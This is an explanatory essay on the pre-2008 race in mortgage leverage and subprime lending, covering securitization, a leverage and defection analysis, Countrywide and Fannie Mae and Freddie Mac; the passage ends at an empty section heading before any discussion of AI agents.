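# The pre-2008 race in leverage and subprime lending: who gained, who paid, and what it implies for AI agents

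## Leverage, subprime lending and what counts as defection

Between 2001 and 2006, American lenders increased their yearly volume of subprime loans, which are higher-interest mortgages for borrowers with weak credit records, from $190 billion to $600 billion (Ashcraft and Schuermann 2008, *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*). Many lenders also relaxed their underwriting standards, the conditions a borrower must meet to get a loan, such as income, down payment and credit record. Many of the banks that bought and repackaged the loans used very little capital of their own. Firms that took these risks tended to grow faster than rivals that held back. Then house prices fell across the country, borrowers defaulted, and many of the fast-growing firms went bankrupt, sold themselves cheaply or took government bailouts.

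Recklessness was profitable for years before it led to collapse, so it is hard to say whether it was a winning strategy without specifying for whom. A shareholder who sold in 2006 did well out of firms that ruined the people who held their shares and bonds in 2008. A rival that kept its standards lost customers during the boom and may or may not have won them back after the collapse.

Most of the dates below come from *Origins of the Crisis*, the opening chapter of a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits.

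- 2001 to 2003: The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cuts its main interest rate to about 1%.
- 2004: House prices begin 27 months of double-digit annual growth. The Federal Reserve starts to raise rates.
- 2005: Private-label securities, which private firms issue without the backing of a government agency or of the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, pass half of all new mortgage securities.
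- Mid-2006: House prices peak.
- April 2007: New Century Financial, the second-largest subprime lender, files for bankruptcy.
- August 2007: The Federal Reserve makes an emergency cut in the rate at which it lends to banks.
- March 2008: JPMorgan Chase buys the investment bank Bear Stearns, with a $30 billion loan from the Federal Reserve.
- September 2008: The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on the 7th. Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy on the 15th, and the Federal Reserve rescues the insurer AIG a day later.
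- May and June 2009: Federal stress tests find that ten of the 19 largest banks need more capital. The recession ends.

### One loan, from broker to investor

Until the early 1970s, banks and savings associations mostly held the mortgages they made until borrowers repaid, according to the preliminary staff report *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), so a lender that misjudged a borrower took the loss. Securitization let lenders pass some of that risk to investors by pooling loans and selling claims on the payments. In 2001, firms issued subprime securities equal to 46% of the subprime loans lenders made; by 2006 the figure was 75%.

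Ashcraft and Schuermann follow one pool of 3,949 subprime mortgages, worth $881 million, that New Century made in the second quarter of 2006. The average loan was $223,221, about 80% of the value of the house, and more than half of the borrowers were refinancing. The usual loan was a version of the "2/28", with a fixed rate for two years (8.64% on the simplest version) and then a floating rate, which would have been about 11.5% at the market rates of the time. A household that initially spent 40% of its gross income on such a loan would have been spending just over 50% by month 31. Ashcraft and Schuermann think lenders made these loans expecting borrowers to refinance before the payment rose, which would work only if house prices kept rising.

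Often a broker found the borrower and earned a fee when the loan closed. The fee did not depend on whether the household kept up its payments. Bitner (2010), a former subprime lender, testified that the industry had filled up with front-line originators who had little or no financial interest in repayment.

The lender, New Century, collected closing costs from the borrower and then sold the loan at a premium. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's illustration, a $100 million pool sells for $102 million. At that rate, the premium on the average loan here would have been about $4,500. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at the company, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis, that a good loan had come to mean one the lender could sell. Her remark appears in *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report.

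The lender did keep some risk. It financed loans awaiting sale with short-term credit from a "warehouse" lender, which might advance $9 million against $10 million of mortgages, leaving the mortgage lender to bear the first $1 million of any loss. It also promised to buy back loans that broke its assurances. The New Century deal contained 26 of these, including that no loan in the pool was already delinquent. But a lender can keep such a promise only if it has enough capital. According to National Mortgage News' *Probe Faults New Century Management*, a court-appointed examiner found that New Century had reduced its reserve for buy-backs in 2006, just as claims were surging, and had understated it by as much as 1000% in one quarter. On 2 March 2007 the company could not meet a demand for more collateral on its warehouse credit, and a month later it went bankrupt, with too little capital to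 honour its buy-back promises.

A Goldman Sachs subsidiary then bought the pool and sold it to a trust, a separate legal entity that would survive the bankruptcy of either firm. The trust issued securities to fund the purchase. A securitizer in Goldman's position earned fees, plus whatever investors paid above face value, and after the sale it was exposed only to the securities it chose to keep. It was supposed to protect investors mainly by checking the loans. The FCIC's *Graphics*, a set of charts from the inquiry, includes figures from Clayton, a firm that banks hired to review mortgages before purchase. From January 2006 to June 2007, Clayton rejected 28% of the loans it reviewed, and the banks accepted 39% of those rejects anyway, or about one in nine of all the loans reviewed. Some of these waivers may have had decent reasons, but that is a large share given that the banks had hired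 Clayton to screen out bad loans.

The trust cut its securities into layers, with the lowest taking losses first and the highest last. The securitizer paid the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's to grade the layers. In one year, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured deals of this kind. A separate company, Ocwen, collected the monthly payments. It charged 0.5% of the balance a year, about $4.4 million, and took this fee before investors received anything.

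Investors held most of the remaining risk, usually through a hired asset manager. In another 2006 deal, the buyers included Fannie Mae, international banks and funds that bought the securities to repackage them again. Ashcraft and Schuermann suggest that the first managers to buy subprime securities checked them independently and saw good value. Managers who stayed out then fell behind, because the securities paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating, and they likely followed without checking. Once investors had stopped checking, securitizers had less reason to check, and the rating agencies' opinion became the only real limit on underwriting. Lenders could get around that limit too, because the agencies had fitted their models to past data in which loose underwriting had not raised losses much. A lender could therefore loosen its terms without lowering the securities' rating. In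 July 2007, about a year after New Century made its loans, the agencies downgraded the lower layers of the deal built from them.

People disagree about who was to blame for the lending standards. Bitner said that his side of the business underwrote to guidelines from the investment firms, and that with so many separate players, each could blame another. In *Understanding the Boom and Bust in Nonprime Mortgage Lending*, Belsky and Richardson (2010) put most of the blame on regulators and the institutions further along the lending chain, because they decided which products brokers and lenders could offer and rewarded volume over performance.

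Banks and other lenders kept some of the risk, although a common summary is that everyone passed it on and nobody held it. By 2007 banking companies had $400 billion of assets in structured investment vehicles, legally separate funds that used short-term borrowing to buy mortgage securities and other assets. When the borrowing dried up, many banks had to take the assets back. Some lenders also kept loans they had made. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, held many of its riskiest adjustable-rate loans because it found them so profitable. Researchers also disagree about how much securitization raised defaults, if it did, according to the staff report on the practice. The distance between borrowers and whoever held their loans can therefore explain only part of the race. A bank that has borrowed enough can hold a bad loan on its own books to the end and still leave most of the loss to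 somebody else.

### How thin capital changes the bet

Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its own capital, or equity. For example, a cautious bank with assets of 100 and equity of 10 has leverage of 10 to 1, while a thinly capitalized bank with the same assets and equity of 3.33 has leverage of 30 to 1. In a normal year in this example, both banks earn 6% on their assets and pay 5% interest on their debt. In a crash year, their assets lose 4% and they still owe the interest.

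| | Cautious bank | Thin bank |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 10 | 3.33 |
| Debt | 90 | 96.67 |
| Normal year: earnings on assets | 6 | 6 |
| Normal year: interest on debt | 4.5 | 4.83 |
| Normal year: profit | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Return on equity | 15% | 35% |
| Crash year: equity left after a loss of 4 and interest | 1.5 | −5.5 |

The thin bank makes less money in total, but on a third of the capital. In the crash, the cautious bank loses 85% of its equity and survives with 1.5. The thin bank fails. Its shareholders lose only their 3.33, because they are not liable for the company's debts, and its lenders are left 5.5 short.

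Let *p* be the chance of a crash in any year. The average yearly return to shareholders is then

- cautious bank: 0.15 × (1 − *p*) − 0.85 × *p* = 0.15 − *p*
- thin bank: 0.35 × (1 − *p*) − 1.00 × *p* = 0.35 − 1.35*p*

The thin bank's shareholders earn a higher average return than the cautious bank's as long as 0.20 is greater than 0.35*p*, or *p* is below about 57%. At 57%, both sets of shareholders would lose about 42% a year on average. At a crash chance of 20%, the cautious bank's shareholders lose 5% a year on average and the thin bank's gain 8%, although the banks hold identical assets. Those assets earn only 4% on average, less than the 5% the banks promised to pay on their debt. The thin bank's shareholders gain at the expense of its lenders, who average about 3.9% instead of the promised 5%.

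This result depends on lenders charging both banks the same 5%. Suppose instead that they raise the thin bank's rate until their own return again averages 5%. The bank's shareholders then pay for the shortfall of 5.5 through higher interest in the good years, their average return becomes 0.35 − 3*p*, and the break-even chance of a crash drops from 57% to 10%. At 10%, the assets earn 5% on average, which is what the debt costs, so leverage brings no advantage. When the chance of a crash is between 10% and 57%, leverage therefore benefits shareholders only because the debt is underpriced. Lenders might underprice it because they trust a high credit rating, because deposit insurance covers them, because they expect a government rescue, or because they lend overnight and think they can withdraw their money in time. Economists call the result moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone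 else will bear part of the loss.

The example covers a single year. Over several years, which bank's shareholders do better depends largely on how much profit the banks pay out before the crash. If the crash follows five normal years and both banks pay out all their profits, the thin bank's shareholders collect 175% of their stake and then lose the stake, which leaves them 75% ahead. The cautious bank's shareholders collect 75%, lose 85%, and end 10% behind. If both banks instead reinvest everything, each keeping its leverage unchanged, the thin bank's shareholders end with nothing, while the cautious bank's shareholders still have about 30% of what they put in, and a working bank.

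The FDIC reports that leverage among the five big investment banks reached 40 to 1 in 2007, so 30 to 1 was not extreme. At 40 to 1, a 2.5% fall in the value of assets is enough to wipe out the owners' equity.

### Defection

In games like the prisoner's dilemma, game theorists call one of the moves defection. In a lending version of the game, two lenders each choose between tight and loose standards, loosening is defection, and each lender ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If only one lender loosens, it gets 4, and its rival loses its customers and gets 1. If both stay tight, each gets 3. If both loosen, they split the market as before but hold worse loans, so each gets 2. A lender does better by loosening whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stays tight and 2 instead of 1 if the rival loosens. So both loosen and get 2, although each would have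 got 3 if both had stayed tight.

A bank defects when it takes a risk that profits it while others hold back, but that leaves all of them worse off if everyone takes it. Defecting doesn't require breaking an agreement, and American lenders had never promised each other to keep their standards up.

The lending race only partly fits the textbook prisoner's dilemma. It had many players and lasted for years, and the gains came long before the losses. Some of the losses also fell on people outside the race. If lenders can shift enough of the losses onto outsiders, they may all gain by loosening standards together, which makes the case more like pollution than a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma also disappears for a cautious bank that can hold out until a crash and still has the capital to buy failed rivals cheaply, because holding back then doesn't give it the worst outcome.

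Calling a firm's conduct defection is fair only if three conditions hold. The first is that the firm gained over cautious rivals. Growth alone does not show this, since nearly everyone in mortgages grew during the boom, so the comparison has to be with firms that declined the same business. Wells Fargo is a partial example. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, told the FCIC that the bank lost revenue and volume by refusing to write option ARMs, adjustable-rate loans on which the borrower could pay less than the interest due, but it made plenty of other high-risk mortgages. Charles Prince of Citigroup described the same competitive pressure in July 2007, when he said that his bank had to dance while the music was playing.

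Defection also requires a shared loss. An owner who bets only his own money and loses it has not defected against anyone. In the leverage example, the shared loss is the 5.5 that the thin bank's lenders never get back. In real crashes, forced sales add to the shared loss. When many leveraged firms have to sell the same securities at once, the price drops, and other holders, including firms that borrowed little, must mark down theirs. The FDIC notes that even institutions not directly involved in securitization had some exposure to the mortgage market through their dealings with those that were.

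The firm must also have had some awareness of the risk. A bank that took reasonable care and honestly believed that house prices could not fall nationwide made a mistake, however expensive, rather than defecting. Requiring certainty of a crash would be too strict, because nobody ever has it. It seems enough that people with authority in the firm knew the loans were getting worse, or had grounds to suspect it and preferred not to look. The FCIC's *Conclusions of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* describes institutions that never examined the securities they traded, did not care to examine them, or knew them to be defective. Those that knew meet this condition, and those that did not care probably do too. For those that simply never looked, we would need to know why. A bank could know that it was buying loans its own reviewers had turned down without foreseeing a worldwide panic. So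 although Belsky and Richardson are right that few people predicted a global crisis from nonprime mortgages, that does not show that banks were unaware of the risk.

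## Countrywide: matching every rival's loans

Countrywide Financial was the largest mortgage lender in the United States. Angelo Mozilo co-founded it in 1969 and led it for nearly 40 years. For much of that time it specialized in fairly low-risk loans that government-sponsored agencies insured or guaranteed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Angelo Mozilo, other former Countrywide execs settle fraud charges*. It later moved into subprime and other high-risk mortgages, as part of a wider shift that cost Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac market share. Countrywide estimated that its share of the mortgage market grew from 11.4% at the end of 2003 to 15.7% in September 2006, according to International Business Times' *Countrywide's Mozilo charged with fraud*.

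Much of the evidence about how Countrywide grew comes from a lawsuit. In June 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued Mozilo, president David Sambol and chief financial officer Eric Sieracki, accusing them of misleading investors. All three settled in October 2010, a week before the trial was due to start, without admitting or denying the allegations, so no jury ever weighed them. The emails the SEC quoted are harder to dispute than its interpretation of them, but the SEC chose which emails to quote.

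### How the strategy worked

According to the SEC (2009), Countrywide widened its underwriting guidelines to match any product a competitor offered, even when the competitor was mainly a subprime lender or the loan fell outside Countrywide's existing guidelines. People inside the company called this the "supermarket" strategy.

Suppose Countrywide starts by requiring proof of income and a 10% down payment. Lender A begins to accept borrowers who state their income without proof, but still requires 10% down. Countrywide is losing customers to A, so it stops requiring proof of income too. Lender B then offers loans with nothing down, but only to borrowers who can prove their income. Countrywide matches that as well. If it has relaxed each rule separately, it can now lend to someone with no proof of income and no down payment, whom both A and B would turn away.

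So a lender that matches everyone can end up looser than any of the rivals it copies. In *Statement at News Conference Announcing Fraud Charges Against Former Countrywide Executives*, Khuzami (2009), the SEC's director of enforcement, alleged that something like this happened. He said that Countrywide had layered risks such as reduced documentation, weak credit scores, little or no equity, and second mortgages that let borrowers put nothing down. The SEC alleged that Countrywide's guidelines were as wide as they had ever been by the end of 2006, and that it was making more and more loans as exceptions to them, although the exceptions defaulted more often.

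Countrywide could say that it was only following its rivals. In the two-lender game, it is sensible to match a rival that has already loosened its standards. Matching can even encourage restraint, because if two lenders compete repeatedly and each knows the other will copy its last move, neither gains much by loosening first.

That doesn't seem to have happened here, probably for two reasons. First, many of the lenders Countrywide copied sold their loans soon after making them, so they could profit from a few good quarters before a bigger rival caught up. Second, the strategy, as the SEC described it, only widened the guidelines, so a competitor that tightened its terms could not expect Countrywide to follow and would have lost customers.

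### The warnings

John McMurray, the chief risk officer, objected to the strategy for years. In a 2005 email to Sambol, he warned that having the widest product line in the industry had put Countrywide "clearly out on the 'frontier' in many areas", according to International Business Times' *Countrywide exec warned about mortgage risks*. In February 2007 he wrote to Sambol that he doubted regulators, investors or rating agencies would like the approach, and that to some it might look as if Countrywide had "ceded our risk standards and balance sheet to whoever has the most liberal guidelines". According to Khuzami, McMurray also asked the company to warn investors about the looser guidelines, but Sambol and Sieracki refused.

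I think his February email is the best short description of what was wrong with matching.

A lender that matches every rival's loans adopts the lending standards of whichever competitor is most desperate for volume or least able to judge a loan. McMurray left Countrywide in August 2007 and became chief credit officer of Washington Mutual, which failed a year later.

Mozilo had his own doubts, mostly about two products. One was the pay-option ARM, which Wells Fargo refused to write. Unpaid interest was added to the debt up to a cap of 115% of the original loan, so a borrower who started with $200,000 could end up owing $230,000 and then face a much higher payment. At an investor conference, Khuzami said, Mozilo called these loans a "sound investment" whose performance was "well understood". The next day he wrote to Sambol that there was evidence of borrowers lying on their applications, that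 borrowers would reach the cap sooner than expected, and that many would struggle with the higher payments. In September 2006 he wrote that the company was "flying blind" on how the loans would perform if unemployment rose and house prices fell.

The other product was the 80/20 loan, a pair of mortgages that together covered the full price of a house. Mozilo called it "the most dangerous product in existence", according to Khuzami, but Countrywide went on selling it.

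Mozilo also repeatedly urged the company to sell all its pay-option loans. According to the SEC's complaint, he thought that they were very risky and that the market had mispriced them. Cutting a risk you no longer understand is ordinarily prudent, but Countrywide was still making these loans, and selling them at a price he thought wrong would have moved the expected losses to the buyers.

The executives denied hiding anything. Mozilo's lawyer said that Countrywide had disclosed its mix of loans and its underwriting standards, and that the market understood them. In 2010 Mozilo asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that the SEC now admitted that shareholders had understood the lending was risky, according to HousingWire's *Countrywide CEO says SEC admits investors knew about risky lending*. The judge refused and added that it remained to be seen whether the SEC could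 convince a jury, according to National Mortgage News' *Mozilo's SEC Trial Set for October*.

This defence may have worked against a charge of misleading investors, but it is weak against a charge of defection, because if shareholders could see that the loans were risky, the executives could too. None of the emails shows that anyone at Countrywide foresaw a nationwide crash, and "flying blind" suggests that Mozilo did not know what to expect. But the emails do suggest that senior people had good reason to worry and kept lending, which is enough awareness to support the charge of defection.

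### Did competition loosen standards elsewhere?

Countrywide may have been unusually reckless, so its history alone cannot show whether competition loosened lending more generally. To find out, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, examined more than 50 million mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006. Federal law requires most lenders in metropolitan areas to report their applications and decisions. The records do not mark which loans were subprime, so the economists used a government list of lenders that specialized in subprime loans. These lenders turned down about 50% of applications on average, compared with 18% for prime lenders.

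For each of 387 metropolitan areas in each year, they estimated an equation of this form:

denial rate = *a* × log(applications) + *b* × log(number of lenders) + *c* × house price growth + local conditions + area effect + year effect + error

The local conditions include income, unemployment and population. The area effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes nationwide changes, such as a cut in interest rates. This leaves a comparison between places where, say, applications grew quickly and places where they grew slowly. If lenders had kept their standards constant, *a* should have been about zero.

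Dell'Ariccia and colleagues separately tested whether incumbents, the lenders already active in an area at the start of the year, rejected fewer people when newcomers took a larger share of applications. The table converts their main estimates into percentage points.

| Change in a metropolitan area | Subprime lenders' denial rate | Prime lenders' denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applications double | −2.1 | +1.7 |
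| Number of lenders doubles | −4.8 | No clear change |
| Annual house price growth is 10 points higher | −3.1 | −1.5 |
| Newcomers' share of applications is 10 points higher (incumbents only) | −1.5 | −0.2 |

Subprime lenders became more lenient and made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes where applications grew faster and where more lenders competed. Prime lenders mostly did not follow this pattern. Their denial rate rose as applications grew, but that increase disappears once the economists adjust for who was applying.

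The last row is the closest to Countrywide's story because it concerns how lenders responded to new rivals. Newcomers had slightly cheaper funding, paying 2.7% interest on their liabilities against 2.9% for incumbents, and Dell'Ariccia and colleagues think this forced local lenders to cut their standards to keep up. But the effect is fairly small. Newcomers received about 8% of subprime applications in an average area and year. A rise of ten percentage points in that share, which would be a big change, goes with a fall of only 1.5 points in a denial rate of about 51%. For all lenders together, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero.

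The economists call the effect of applications substantial because an increase of one standard deviation lowers subprime denial rates by 4 points. But an increase that large means about three and a half times as many applications. Much of the variation in applications is probably the difference between big and small cities, rather than growth within any one city.

Several other things could explain the pattern:

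- **House prices.** Lenders may have relaxed because rising prices made their collateral look safer. The equation allows for price growth, but loose lending can also push prices up. To separate the two, the economists used an unusual source of variation, the "Rapture Index", which tracks signs of the end of the world. Earlier research had found that when the index rose, house prices rose faster in places with many evangelicals. The link between prices and denials survived this test.
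- **Securitization.** Subprime lenders rejected fewer people in areas where lenders sold more of their loans within a year. A share ten points higher goes with a denial rate about 1.2 points lower up to 2003, and about 2.3 points lower from 2004. The link with applications remained after the economists allowed for this, but a lender that can sell its loans has less to lose by matching a rival, so the two explanations overlap.
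- **Reverse causality.** People may apply more often where they expect approval. When the economists used only the growth in applications that they could predict from people moving into an area, applications still went with fewer denials. In the same test, though, the effect of the number of lenders changed sign and was no longer statistically significant.
- **Better applicants.** The data contain no credit scores. The economists used 2000 lending decisions to predict later ones from income, loan size and other details, and still found that subprime lenders had become more lenient. They could not rule out an improvement in credit records that the data do not capture.

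Lending standards could also fall without lenders copying each other. In ordinary times, an applicant the bank doesn't know may well have been rejected by another bank, so careful checks are worthwhile. In a boom, more of these applicants are new borrowers whom no bank has rejected. The average applicant is therefore better, and each bank can profitably check less. This could explain the effect of applications, but it less easily explains the effect of new lenders on incumbents.

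In the first version of their paper, Dell'Ariccia, Laeven and Igan (2008) wrote that the entry of new, large lenders had led incumbents to lower their standards. But in the summary of the published article, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) emphasized growing demand for credit.

The study gives moderate support to the idea that competition loosened subprime lending well beyond Countrywide. It probably misses some of the loosening, because denial rates reflect only whether lenders approved loans, and much of the change at Countrywide was in the kinds of loans it approved.

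### The collapse, and what it cost

Countrywide depended on short-term borrowing. When lenders stopped providing it in the funding crisis of August 2007, the company drew $11.5 billion from a credit line instead. It lost $1.6 billion in the second half of the year. On 1 July 2008, Bank of America bought it for $2.5 billion. Shareholders who had held their stock since early 2007 lost more than 90% of their money.

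The low price was misleading because Bank of America also took on Countrywide's legal liabilities. Buying a failed rival cheaply pays off only if the buyer can estimate what it owes. Bank of America agreed to a $600 million settlement with Countrywide's former investors. In June 2011 it agreed to pay $8.5 billion to holders of Countrywide's mortgage securities, more than three times what it had paid for the company. In August 2014 it reached a $16.65 billion settlement with the Justice Department and other authorities, which also covered its own conduct and that of Merrill Lynch, an investment bank it had bought.

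Mozilo did much better than the shareholders who kept their stock. In the last three months of 2006, he set up four plans for selling his shares. The SEC alleged that between November 2006 and August 2007 he exercised more than 5.1 million stock options and sold the shares for nearly $140 million. It called this insider trading. Mozilo said he was putting his personal finances in order, and his lawyer said the sales were entirely lawful.

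Mozilo's settlement came to $67.5 million and barred him for life from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC (2010) called his $22.5 million penalty the largest it had ever received from a senior executive of a public company. The other $45 million was repayment of alleged gains, but little or none of it came from Mozilo. *Final Judgment as to Defendant Angelo Mozilo* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2010) counted $25 million from the shareholder settlement towards it, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Bank of America and Countrywide's insurers covered the full $45 million under his employment contract. The penalty he paid personally was about 16% of what he had received for the shares, which left him with roughly $117 million before taxes and other costs.

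## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: losing market share, then following

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to households themselves. They pool the mortgages and sell securities backed by the pools. They also guarantee the payments, so when a borrower defaults, the company takes the loss instead of the investor. The government founded Fannie Mae in 1938 and turned it over to private shareholders in 1968. Congress chartered Freddie Mac in 1970, partly to compete with it. Investors assumed that the government would rescue either company if necessary, so they lent to both at rates close to those the Treasury paid. This underpriced debt made leverage profitable.

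### How two buyers held standards up

For decades the two companies were the main buyers of ordinary mortgages. They set national rules for the "conforming" loans they would accept, and a lender that ignored the rules might be unable to sell its loans. The rules were fairly strict. *Dissenting Statement* (Wallison, 2011), an FCIC member's dissent from the commission's report, cites a sample of 25,804 loans that Fannie Mae reviewed from 1988 to early 1992. Over 78% of them were for no more than 80% of the value of the house.

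Simkovic (2013), in *Competition and Crisis in Mortgage Securitization*, argues that the companies' size let them enforce these rules. They could make a lender buy back a loan that didn't meet the lender's promises. Private securitizers had a similar right, but they had weaker contracts and used it less. Bank of America reported selling $1.1 trillion of loans to the two companies from 2004 to 2008, and they made claims on about 2% of that. Investors and insurers made claims on less than 1.5% of the $963 billion it sold into private securitizations, even though those loans defaulted far more often and one would therefore expect more claims on them.

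The harsher penalty was to stop buying a lender's loans altogether, which usually put it out of business. Simkovic cites Fannie Mae cutting off New Century in March 2007, but this is a weak example because New Century was already failing. He also describes how Fannie Mae dropped another lender, First Beneficial, in the late 1990s after discovering fraud, but didn't tell other buyers. First Beneficial survived for several more years on funding from Ginnie Mae, a government agency that guarantees mortgage securities. Cutting off a lender is therefore an effective penalty only if the lender can't get funding elsewhere.

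### The loss of share

From 2004, lenders could sell their loans to many buyers other than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Conforming loans, the two companies' core business, fell from 62% of new mortgages in 2003 to 33% in 2006, according to Simkovic. Subprime loans rose from 7 or 8% of the market to between 18 and 20%. Alt-A loans, which often lacked proof of income or had other risky terms, rose from 3% or less to a peak of 13% in 2006. Private firms securitized most of these riskier loans. They issued $134 billion of subprime securities in 2002 and $507 billion in 2005, when private-label securities of all kinds overtook those of the two companies and Ginnie Mae.

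Large lenders that had depended on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also moved into subprime lending. In 1998 the six biggest subprime lenders were firms such as The Money Store and Green Tree Financial. By 2007 the six included divisions of Citigroup, HSBC and Wells Fargo, along with Countrywide, which was matching every type of loan its rivals offered.

The two companies could keep their standards and lose business, or buy more of what lenders now wanted to sell. The FCIC's majority concluded that the companies loosened their standards to stay dominant. Franklin Raines, who ran Fannie Mae before 2005, gave the same reason in a 2010 letter to the Wall Street Journal, writing that the companies had changed their credit standards "in order to regain market share". But he had an interest in saying so, because he blamed the companies' collapse on loans they bought from 2005 to 2007, after he had left.

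The table shows Edward Pinto's estimates of what the companies bought, in billions of dollars. Pinto is a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae, and his estimates appear in Wallison's dissent. He counts a loan as subprime if the borrower's credit score was below 660, even if the lender called it prime.

| Bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
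| Subprime loans | 262 | 144 | 139 | 138 | 195 |
| Alt-A loans | 77 | 64 | 77 | 157 | 178 |
| Private-label subprime securities | 82 | 180 | 169 | 110 | 62 |
| Private-label Alt-A securities | 12 | 30 | 36 | 43 | 15 |
| Total | 433 | 418 | 421 | 448 | 450 |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's total purchases of risky loans barely changed, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they suddenly turned to risky lending to win back customers. But their conforming business was shrinking, so risky loans probably made up a growing share of what they bought. The mix of risky loans also changed, with purchases of Alt-A loans more than doubling between 2005 and 2007.

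The third row is the oddest because the companies were helping to fund the firms that were taking their market. From 2002 to 2006 they bought a third of all private-label subprime securities. They bought mainly the highest-rated layers, and as buyers of finished securities they had much less say over the individual loans.

### Early 2007, and the government takeover

Private securitizers began to pull out in late 2006, but in the first half of 2007 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought 57% more mortgages with high loan-to-value ratios (loans for more than 80% of the house's value).

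*Concentration in Mortgage Markets* (Elul, Gupta and Musto, 2020), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, proposes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought more loans partly to hold up house prices. It found no sign that their purchases grew most where private firms retreated most, as would be expected if they were simply picking up business their rivals had dropped. A company that already guarantees a large share of the mortgages in a city loses heavily if prices there fall. New loans support prices by bringing in buyers or letting struggling owners refinance instead of selling, which protects the old loans. A small lender would bear the risk of the new loans and get almost none of the benefit.

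If this is right, risky purchases should have grown most where the companies already had a large market share and where builders could not easily add houses, since extra demand raises prices more there. The economists found this pattern when they compared metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2008. In an area where a 1% rise in prices brings 1% more housing, each extra percentage point of market share was associated with an increase of 0.23 percentage points in the proportion of high loan-to-value mortgages among the companies' purchases in early 2007. The effect of market share on purchases was five times as large for borrowers with credit scores just below 620, where the companies had more discretion, as for those just above. Fannie Mae's purchases followed its own market share and not Freddie Mac's, as expected if each company was protecting its own loans.

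The study cannot establish how much of the 57% came from this motive, because it explains differences between areas better than it explains the national total. After allowing for the companies' earlier purchases, the economists still find that filling the gap left by rivals accounts for some of the variation. A Freddie Mac executive told investors in May 2007 that the subprime market was an opportunity both to earn returns and to provide some stability, so the motives were probably mixed. Still, if Elul and colleagues are even partly right, the companies made the last round of risky purchases to protect themselves from risks they had already taken, not in response to competition, since their competitors were leaving the market.

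Following their competitors did not save Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On 7 September 2008 their regulator put both companies into conservatorship, taking control of them and keeping them running. The Treasury promised to cover any shortfall in their net worth. Policymakers wiped out the shareholders but protected the companies' debt in full, at a large public cost. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas explain why in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a separate dissent from the FCIC's report. Regulators let banks hold unlimited amounts of this debt, as if the Treasury had issued it, and firms used it as collateral for short-term loans. A default could have set off a chain of failures, and new mortgage lending would have almost stopped because private securitization had already collapsed. In 2008 the two companies and Ginnie Mae accounted for over 95% of new mortgage securities, the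 highest share in 20 years.

### The case for a race to the bottom

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues studied competition between lenders for borrowers. Simkovic studied the next stage, in which securitizers compete for loans. If one securitizer rejects a loan, the lender can offer it to another, and lenders did resubmit rejected loans in new pools. A securitizer that checks loans carefully therefore loses supply to one that doesn't. Lenders were also getting bigger. By 2004 the top ten made more than half of all mortgages, and they were selling to a fragmented group of buyers.

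To measure this shift, Simkovic built an index for each large lender:

index = conventional loans as a share of the lender's own business ÷ the lender's share of all conventional loans

Conventional loans here are roughly those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy. Suppose 80% of a lender's loans are conventional and it makes 5% of all conventional loans. Its index is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so it depends on the two companies more than they depend on it. If it moves into subprime so that only half of its loans are conventional, and grows to make 10% of all conventional loans, the index drops to 5. For the large lenders Simkovic tracked, the index was low from 2004 to 2007, when lenders made the worst loans.

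The match in timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index falls automatically when a lender switches to subprime. It would fall the same way if the lender switched because investors wanted subprime securities, even if the two companies' bargaining power played no part.

Simkovic also looks further back. In his account, competing private firms have securitized American mortgages on a large scale in three periods, and each ended in collapse:

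- **1880s.** Brokers had been selling farm mortgages one at a time to investors who could inspect each loan. Mortgage companies then began to pool a few hundred loans and sell bonds against the pool. Investors stopped looking at the loans and relied on the company's reputation. Standards slipped, and some companies used mortgages already in default as collateral. The market failed in the 1890s.
- **1920s.** Title insurance companies guaranteed pools of city mortgages and sold shares in them. They had too little capital to honour the guarantees when defaults rose.
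- **2000s.** The private-label boom ended when the market collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

By contrast, the market was fairly stable for decades after the Second World War, when Fannie Mae, later joined by Freddie Mac, dominated it. Three collapses are a small sample, though, and concentration was not the only difference in the stable period. The government also backed the main buyers, and they kept the risk of default. In the 1880s and 1920s, the trouble may have come less from the number of competitors than from investors relying on guarantees that nobody had the capital to honour.

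The performance of the loans is better evidence. At the end of 2010, 3.8% of Freddie Mac's loans and 4.5% of Fannie Mae's were at least 90 days late or in foreclosure, compared with 9.9% of loans held by banks and savings institutions and 32.6% of those in private-label subprime securities. These are Freddie Mac's figures, but the FCIC found a similar gap among comparable borrowers: with credit scores below 660, privately securitized loans were more than four times as likely to be seriously delinquent as Fannie and Freddie loans. Simkovic accepts that size may be only part of the reason.

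The most direct evidence that competition lowered standards comes from federal bank examiners. They reported that national banks tightened mortgage standards from 2000 to 2003 and eased them from 2004 to 2007, and that the banks that eased did so mainly because of competition. This doesn't show that a concentrated market is always safer. If Elul and colleagues are right, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's dominance gave them a reason to buy riskier loans once house prices began to turn.

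### The case against federal housing policy

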